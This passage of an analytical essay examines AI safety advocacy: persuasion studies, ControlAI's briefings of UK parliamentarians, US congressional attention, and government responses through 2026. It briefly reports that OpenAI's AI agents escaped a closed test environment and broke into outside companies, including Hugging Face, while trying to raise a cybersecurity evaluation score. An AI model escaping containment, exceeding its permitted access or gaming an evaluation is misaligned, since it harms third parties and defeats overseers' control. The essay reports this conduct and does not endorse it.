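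Longer exposure to the argument may have a different effect from a short message. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees of an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

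The researchers could match both surveys for 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. Another 29 raised it and six lowered it. People who knew little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

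The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed beforehand with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. In a 2023 poll that used the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed. The study had no comparison group, one of its authors was the speaker, and people answered the second survey just after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree. Nobody checked whether their views lasted or whether they did anything afterwards. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their results suggest that some interested newcomers will listen to the argument rather than be put off by it, but such people are a much easier audience than the general public.

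### Does extinction talk serve the industry?

Other critics believe that extinction messages work, but to the benefit of AI companies. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, compares these companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco executives answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe instead. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and presents the companies as the only ones able to control their technology.

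Kayser-Bril points out that Musk and other executives backed the 2023 call for a pause but did not pause their own work. In September that year, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and then praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. He adds that she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

This sequence shows that a politician can combine talk of extinction with support for voluntary rules, but not that one led to the other. The Commission's main proposal to loosen the Act came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and there were other reasons for it, including worries about European competitiveness. Kayser-Bril himself thinks the executives probably didn't plan the strategy together, and suggests that they saw the power of the idea and used it.

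Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into separate claims. One is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, but they consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Another is that talk of extinction lets executives dominate the debate. They answer that executives are prominent in many industries without such talk, and that academics and civil society figures also signed the best-known warnings. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the reply is not neutral.

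Swoboda and colleagues offer suggestive evidence from legislation in California. The governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because he thought it overlooked the dangers of smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. But California is only one state, and nobody knows how many more bills on present harms it would have passed without the debate about catastrophe. The researchers accept that some trade-offs can occur, for example between rules on biased training data and measures against a future loss of control.

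*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the claim that worrying about one danger from AI makes people worry less about others.

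Attention to catastrophic AI risk may still crowd out attention to present harms in legislatures, where time is limited. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to superintelligence has none left for discrimination in hiring, even if its members worry about both. Researchers could test this by checking whether questions and hearings about present harms fell below their earlier trend when attention to catastrophic risk rose. They would also need to account for the opposite possibility, that alarm about catastrophe persuades a committee to hold more AI hearings overall.

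Whether warnings about extinction help AI companies probably depends on what the speaker demands. A warning does a company little harm if it ends with a request for trust and voluntary commitments, but threatens its business if it comes with a demand for a compulsory pause. Critics who examine only the warning will miss this difference, although advocates and executives who signed the same statement in 2023 may want very different laws.

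### Data centres, children and jobs

Local opposition to data centres has been far larger than anything AI safety groups have mobilised. In 2026, campaigners counted more than 800 American groups in 49 states organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. In a Gallup poll that May, seven in ten Americans opposed having one near their community. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures, and the developer's project failed. PauseAI's protest in London in February 2026, its largest up to then, drew about 300 people, far more than in May 2024 but still a small crowd for a city of nine million.

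The two campaigns differ in much more than their messages, so comparing them does not show that concrete messages work better. Residents who oppose a data centre have a nearby target and a simple demand, and they can expect higher electricity bills or constant noise if they lose. They can also put their case to a council that has the power to refuse permission. People who want to halt the development of superintelligence have to influence national governments and companies on several continents, and better messaging would not change that.

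Local campaigners also have the advantage that a council must deal with a developer's application, much as the Dutch courts had to deal with Urgenda's lawsuit. This bears on the prior-attention claim. The residents' success is good evidence that organised opposition can change a decision an authority must make anyway, but much weaker evidence about whether campaigners can interest an authority in something it could ignore.

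Most of these residents oppose data centers because of water use, power bills and changes to the landscape, not because of AI safety. A company that loses in one town can build in another, but widespread opposition could slow the growth of computing power, which some AI safety groups would welcome. Even so, refusing a permit does not make any model safer, and residents might drop their objections if a company paid for its own power supply.

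Children's safety has led more directly to rules about AI itself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" rose after news reports of the case, having stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of previous years. That autumn California passed the first state law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

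These cases fit Birkland's account of focusing events, since organisations campaigning for children's safety online were ready to explain what they wanted changed. However, the California bill was under way before the Raine lawsuit, and earlier deaths had already prompted lawsuits and concern, so the Raine case at most added to existing attention.

Jobs are an unusual case because many people worry about them but few have organised politically. A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The focus groups suggest that people have not organised partly because they see their careers as their own responsibility. Workers have been more effective where they already had a union. Hollywood writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 after a strike of almost five months, although the limits are in a contract rather than a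 law.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that mobilisation over everyday harms will create demand for wider measures, including some that reduce catastrophic risk. There is a partial precedent in Britain. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father's campaign against harmful material on social media helped build support for the Online Safety Act of 2023, which covers far more than the content she had seen. But the government was already working on internet safety, and had published proposals the month before she died. The Act was also about online platforms, as the campaign had been, whereas a parent who wants age limits on chatbots would have to take up quite a different cause to support independent testing of the most powerful models.

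Nobody seems to have measured how often people make that move. A campaign group could do so fairly cheaply by inviting people who sign a petition about chatbots and children to sign another about frontier models a few months later. If it first sent a random selection of them material connecting the two issues, it could also find out whether making the connection helps or puts people off.

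## Briefing legislators directly

Advocates can brief legislators in person without first winning over the public or waiting for journalists. They need a legislator to answer an email and then meet for perhaps 45 minutes, long enough to explain a danger and ask the legislator to act on it. One AI campaign has published enough figures to show roughly where in this process legislators drop out.

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, started contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff working on it. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement on AI, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

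These figures come from an assessment by the forum user lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some ControlAI staff. They got much of their data from ControlAI, let it comment on a draft, and concluded that it deserved more funding. They disclose this conflict of interest, and their figures are detailed enough for readers to check some of the conclusions.

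### Where the campaign lost people

ControlAI works in five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and action in parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the early steps. As a ControlAI policy adviser, she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. At first she looked for politicians with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others as well, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She also kept writing to people who did not answer, because a busy politician may have missed the first two emails. The assessment gives no figure for those who never replied, but the campaign probably lost most people at the outreach stage.

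García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, so MPs rarely have anyone to research the subject. She found that politicians would not accept a claim about extinction on her word alone, so she showed them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. Some still objected that executives exaggerate to attract investment. One said a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous.

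Politicians seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she judged her success by what they did afterwards. About one in three signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate at 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. If one in three of the first 70 politicians signed, and 48.5% of all 160 did, then about 55 of the later 90, or roughly 60%, must have signed. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, and it could show later politicians a longer list of colleagues who had signed. Growing attention to AI may also have made persuasion easier, as the amplification model predicts.

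The conversion rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 must have come in other ways. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them.

| Stage | Number by early May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meetings | More than 160 |
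| Signatures | 125 |
| Public statements about extinction risk | 20 |
| MPs proposing amendment NC12 | 12 |
| House of Lords debates | 2 |
| Changes in the law | 0 |

Many politicians who signed did not go on to speak publicly, which is unsurprising because signing commits them to fairly little. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called extinction risk a global priority, and superintelligent systems would compromise national security. Signatories also ask the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. A politician can agree with all of this without expecting extinction or supporting any particular bill.

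This may reconcile ControlAI's results with a much more pessimistic view of persuasion. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, by the head of the think tank CeSIA, argues that a single meeting achieves almost nothing. It cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Half of the politicians ControlAI briefed could have signed even if few of them changed their minds much.

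### Comparisons with other campaigns

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 in about a year, starting in 2011. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has averaged about 45 a year since 2020.

However, these totals include different kinds of politicians. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 46 were MPs. ControlAI therefore gained about 35 MPs a year, roughly the same rate as Zero Hour, which signed up 192 in five and a half years. That is well under half the rate of the People's Pledge, whose 87 supporters were all MPs. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from peers and members of devolved legislatures.

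ControlAI's lead in efficiency is also doubtful. The assessment credits it with about 31 signatures a year for each person working on parliament. Zero Hour had one or two such staff, which implies between 22 and 45 signatures each.

All eight comparison campaigns were well known and relatively successful, so ControlAI might look better beside a random selection. But the comparison also uses the measure most likely to favour a briefing campaign, the number of names collected per year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. As lgonza acknowledges, the campaigns in the comparison that achieved legislation or constitutional change had also built public support.

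Advocates can lose parliamentary supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI counted 125 supporters two days before Scotland and Wales voted, so some of those in the devolved legislatures may no longer hold office.

### What happened to amendment NC12

On 18 March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues proposed a new clause, NC12, for a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI worked with him on the clause, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

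NC12 would have let the government make regulations allowing a minister to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems were compromised, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the situation posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks included large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life. The minister would then have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have applied to the High Court for relief. A separate duty required a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

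The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), Sobel said he would not push NC12 to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, also supported it. Both cited Claude Mythos, an AI model with such strong hacking abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had held it back from public release.

MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote on NC12, which would almost certainly have lost. Computer Weekly had reported that the government did not endorse the proposal, and an amendment from the official Opposition lost by 258 votes to 151 that day. Backbenchers often propose amendments they do not expect to pass, because a minister then has to respond.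 Campaigners also commonly help with drafting. Another MP in the debate thanked the Campaign for Secure Technology for preparing his two amendments and his speech.

ControlAI's next proposal was much more ambitious. On 8 September, Sobel was due to present the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems, and would create new criminal offences to enforce the ban. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. If such measures follow, it will be hard to separate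 ControlAI's influence from that of the summer's AI incidents.

### Which kind of attention was missing?

According to lgonza, ControlAI started without inside contacts, public pressure or parliamentary recognition of the issue. If that is right, its progress is strong evidence against the prior-attention claim.

But the executive was already paying attention. The UK government had hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up an institute to study the most advanced systems. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said publicly that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and García Martínez recommends quoting him in briefings. In its statement, ControlAI asks the government to keep an earlier promise. There was a little recognition even in Parliament, where the Commons science committee had listed the existential threat among 12 challenges for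 AI governance in August 2023.

Ordinary parliamentarians seem to have lacked interest in extinction risk. Before the campaign, lgonza found only one serving legislator anywhere, US Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement about it. The case counts against the level version of the prior-attention claim if the issue is defined as extinction risk and the arena as Parliament. It is much weaker evidence if the issue is defined as AI in general. It also does little to challenge the version based on responsibility, because a government department already handled AI safety, or the trend version, because attention to AI had been rising since ChatGPT's release.

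The two Lords debates are better evidence than the signatures because they used some of Parliament's limited time. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the debate on 29 January 2026 by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both debates took place months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain them.

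Some of these politicians might still have taken up the issue without ControlAI. lgonza argues that ControlAI must have been a major contributor because parliamentarians have acknowledged extinction risk so strongly only in the UK. This is not very convincing, since members of the US Congress were already discussing loss of control in 2025, and the UK had also hosted the summit. Canada is stronger evidence of ControlAI's influence. One ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers there in roughly nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

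ControlAI could produce much stronger evidence by approaching MPs in a random order. Hansard records what MPs say in the chamber, so researchers could check whether MPs approached early mentioned superintelligence more often than those not yet approached. They could also test the prior-attention claim directly for individual politicians by checking whether the effect was larger for MPs who had spoken about AI before.

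### The Center for AI Policy

Over two years, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and its eight briefings reached more than 150 staff members. It wrote a model law that would require licences for the most advanced AI, with evaluations by independent auditors. It also drafted narrower proposals on whistleblowers, cyber security and planning for advanced AI, since these had a better chance of passing.

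CAIP's former staff say that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills. One edit gave a safety office more powers. Three sponsors of other bills quoted CAIP in their press releases. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican representative whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI executives about their voluntary security commitments in language that echoed its survey of candidates. These are the organisation's own claims, and a former employee concedes that nobody really knows how much difference the organisation made.

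Three edits from 400 meetings is about one for every 135 meetings. That rate is lower than ControlAI's, but the two organisations wanted different things. An edit that gives a regulator more power could matter far more than 100 signatures if the bill becomes law. CAIP's leadership also estimated that the average congressional staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so one meeting might take all of that time.

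CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Some former staff blamed funders for setting too high a bar for advocacy. Funders worried that clumsy lobbying could tie AI safety to one political party or lock in a bad law. Many funders had research backgrounds. They may also have preferred projects with quick, visible results, which lobbying rarely produces.

Others who knew the funding world replied that CAIP itself was the main problem. It had hired too quickly and lacked technical expertise, and two founding staff members had left early, partly over disagreements about strategy. At least one former employee came to accept that these mistakes mattered more than he or she had thought. Not all funders were hostile, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CAIP money. The head of CeSIA thought CAIP's strategy was sound and did not understand why it lost funding. The closure is poor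 evidence about whether briefings work, because the funders had no reliable way to measure CAIP's influence.

### Fellows and expert staff

An expert who works in a legislator's office can explain AI every week, whereas a visiting advocate may get one meeting. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, was financing AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains and places them. Some fellows worked for congressional committees with an important role in AI legislation.

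Critics told Politico that this network could shift attention from existing harms to distant catastrophes. They also feared that it would promote licensing rules that favoured leading AI companies, and pointed to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the institute was independent and did not place fellows to pursue a policy agenda. Two months later, Politico reported that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were also supporting a separate fellowship that placed AI experts in Senate offices.

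Knowing who paid a fellow's salary does not show whether the fellow changed a bill. Fellowships are also a poor test of the prior-attention claim because offices choose whether to take a fellow, and a senator who takes on an AI expert has probably already decided that AI matters.

This fits a theory that the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff published in 2006. They argued that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already share their goals, by giving them information and labour that their offices lack. If they are right, fellows help interested legislators do more but rarely make other legislators interested. ControlAI's approaches to politicians who knew little about AI fit the theory less well, though those who agreed to meet may already have been more sympathetic than those who ignored the emails.

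### Members of Congress who discuss advanced AI

According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 current members of Congress, or about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The figure comes from a tracker by the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on advanced AI. The head of CeSIA counts only about three members who push for safety measures even when it hurts or isolates them.

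The same essay states that the number has doubled about every 5.5 months, from a handful in early 2023. That rate is inconsistent with an increase from five members to 40 over 40 months, which is three doublings, or about one every 13 months. At the faster rate, five members would have grown to more than 700, but Congress has only 535 voting members. The faster rate may describe a shorter period or a different count, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how many members will soon be discussing the issue.

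A separate count, *What Washington Says About AGI*, found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously. It used one language model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, and it describes its results as subjective and noisy. The 20 include Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, who worry that the United States might lose an AI race to China. Members who talk about AGI may therefore want faster development rather than more caution. The two counts use different methods, so they do not show that the number doubled from 20 to 40.

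At a 2025 House hearing on competition with authoritarian states, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network used his testimony to warn about superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, who told him that his testimony had made clear how serious the threat was and asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. Beall was not the only source of this concern. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by thezvi, quotes an account of the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opening the hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about AI that had escaped human control. Beall had an audience because the committee already cared about China, and he drew some of its attention to a different danger.

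Outside events probably explain much of the recent growth in congressional interest. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) links lawmakers' fears about losing control of AI to recent cyber incidents. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* reports that lawmakers paid little attention to AI between the Senate's closed-door briefings in the previous Congress and the news about Mythos. The 2025 hearing suggests this is an exaggeration, but even the head of CeSIA concedes that Mythos may have raised awareness of cyber risks more than all civil society groups combined. AI companies' own statements also mattered. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced his proposed ban on 3 September 2026, he pointed to AI leaders' admissions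 that they were losing control of their technology.

Briefings may still affect what politicians conclude from such events. The head of CeSIA found in meetings with ministers' advisers that Mythos made officials more concerned about hacking but seldom about loss of control. ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in over 90 congressional offices, in about nine months with little more than one full-time employee on the work. Researchers could check whether members from those offices were more likely than others to connect later incidents with loss of control. But unless ControlAI chose the offices at random, the members it briefed might have been more interested from the start.

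## Access to governments before and after AI incidents

ControlAI needed more than 160 meetings to build its list of supporters in the UK's legislatures, and none of its proposals has become law. Advocates have far fewer people to persuade in the executive branch. A president can sign an order, and a prime minister can call a summit or set up a research institute, without waiting for a vote. But their successors can cancel these measures just as easily, whereas laws are hard to repeal because they are hard to pass.

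The prior-attention claim is also harder to test in the executive branch than in a legislature. Hundreds of legislators leave a daily record of questions and speeches, but a government's attention to AI risk may depend on one leader and a few advisers, who mostly talk in private. Researchers have to rely on guest lists, journalists' sources and the wording of any policy the government adopts.

### The summit and the executive order of 2023

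In 2023 the British and American governments took up catastrophic AI risk without any accident to prompt them. That March, the UK government published a white paper on AI that proposed no new regulator and gave little space to catastrophic risk. On 24 May, two months after GPT-4's release and the pause letter, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety.

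The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also turned a taskforce from earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

AI safety specialists had unusually good access to this work. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's early partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had published the statement on extinction, and ARC Evals, a research group that had tested GPT-4 before its release and later became METR. When the government wanted to act, specialists already had a method for testing models, much as Kingdon's framework would predict.

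More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union federations, signed an open letter that described the summit as a closed-door event dominated by large technology companies.

Sunak had his own reasons for holding the summit. He had said in June that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation. In October he said the government would not rush to regulate. Companies agreed to let governments test their models, but no law required them to. Advocates and company leaders therefore seem to have influenced what the government worried about and whom it hired, but not its reluctance to legislate.

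In the United States, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023. In July, seven companies made safety promises, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and the administration said it would follow them with an executive order and seek bipartisan legislation. President Biden signed the order on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit began. It required developers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training and their safety test results. Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI.

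That December, Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, and the order's reporting rules resembled Open Philanthropy's priorities. This is better evidence of influence than a guest list because it connects particular people with provisions in the order. But RAND also advises the government on many other subjects, often at officials' request, so its involvement may mean that officials were already interested.

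The pause letter's requests offer a rough standard for judging what the governments did. Besides a six-month pause, its signatories wanted governments to track highly capable systems, set up auditing and certification, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. The order introduced some tracking, and both governments set up institutes that did safety research. Neither government adopted the pause, compulsory certification or new liability rules. Specialists had been discussing most of these ideas before the letter, so even the measures the governments adopted may owe little to it.

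Unexpected sources can also influence a single leader. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told AP that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. ChatGPT would probably have led both governments to act on AI even without the advocates and specialists, but they would probably have done less about AI's most extreme risks.

### What changed in 2025

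President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Six days earlier, in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) had welcomed another Biden order, on data centres. She recalled representing the United States at the 2023 summit and wrote that her vision for AI depended on America remaining the global leader. Trump kept the aim of leadership but dropped most of the safety policy Biden had combined with it.

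Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" with the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris summit's declaration. The same week, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

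An election explains the end of Biden's order but only part of the change in Paris. Emmanuel Macron was president of France during both summits, and his government had settled on the new name and a wider programme before Trump won. Evidently, advocates can lose access without a change of government. Whittlestone also mentions competing priorities and a growing sense of international competition as possible reasons for the shift. Britain kept its institute after electing a Labour government in July 2024, so institutions that advocates helped create can survive a change of government.

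The measures that survived in the United States tended to serve a purpose besides AI safety. A White House fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project describes a Biden-era rule that would require federally funded researchers, from 2025, to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that followed a screening framework. Screening makes it harder to obtain the material for a biological weapon. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise the framework, but his AI plan that July still called for a screening requirement. The duty to report on very large AI models had no such support and ended with the order.

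This fits Whittlestone's advice to develop proposals that both reduce AI risk and serve goals a government already has. She also advised advocates to prepare for an incident that might revive interest in safety.

The American case complicates the prior-attention claim. The new administration paid a lot of attention to AI, issuing an action plan and several executive orders in its first year, yet safety advocates had less influence than under Biden. An executive's attention to AI in general is therefore a poor guide to whether it will listen to warnings about catastrophe. The claim fits better if it refers to attention to AI safety specifically, but then campaigners must first create the attention that the claim treats as a precondition.

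Large companies can lose favour too. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. By the end of September, Anthropic's chief executive had signed an accord with Trump at the White House.

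### Before and after the July incident

Anthropic published a detailed legislative proposal in June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, alongside an essay on AI policy by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. They would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one.

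Some campaigners considered this far too little. Amadori, a member of ControlAI's staff, responded in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not only its deployment.

Politicians were also discussing AI by then, although often for other reasons. On 14 July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that House Democrats were holding a session on AI policy that day and that support for a moratorium on data centres was growing in the party. The newsletter's main story was a warning from economists and AI experts about economic disruption.

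A week later, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. Other companies, including Anthropic, also disclosed incidents, though Amodei considers these less severe.

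On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) explains that they wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. They did not demand an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi) quotes an OpenAI statement that the company hoped to contribute to the work on these tools.

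The letter was about automating AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. In the July incident, agents attacked outside targets during a test. Because these are different issues, the signatories' main concern probably predated the incident, which may have given them a larger audience rather than a new argument.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave both concerns as reasons to slow down. He proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training, and he wrote that a pause had made little sense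 in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's criticism of the commercial race but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

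Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them, whereas Birkland expects an industry to call an accident an isolated failure. Campaigners benefited, because an executive who warns about his own product is harder to dismiss than a protester. However, company leaders could also steer the discussion towards measures they were willing to accept, such as evaluators and pacing, rather than the bans that ControlAI and PauseAI wanted.

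The employees' letter counts as AI safety advocacy, because its signatories organised to get a government to act on severe risks. Parts of Amodei's essay also count. Anyone who credits "advocates" with the events of autumn 2026 therefore needs to say whether they mean campaign groups or people inside the companies.

Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted the investigation, although it may have drawn more attention to it.

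On 25 September, after Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI with China. This came closer than any other official step to the international coordination the employees wanted. But four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

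### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of safeguards. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team would check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls, and an independent board committee would oversee the whole process.

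The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

Four of the six companies had also signed Biden's voluntary commitments in July 2023, which included testing by outside experts. The accord adds a board committee and an explicit promise to keep models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. That promise matches the July incident so closely that the incident probably inspired it.

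The four layers also closely resemble the financial controls of American listed companies, which include internal checks, an outside auditor and an independent audit committee. Congress tightened these controls in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, and created a public board to supervise the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of that board. If its drafters borrowed from corporate law, part of its content came from neither AI safety groups nor AI companies. This would fit the "garbage can" model, in which organisations reach for solutions that already exist.

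An auditor argued in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because otherwise those who do the work properly could lose business to those who do not. He has a commercial interest in such rules, but Anthropic had tried to address the same problem in June.

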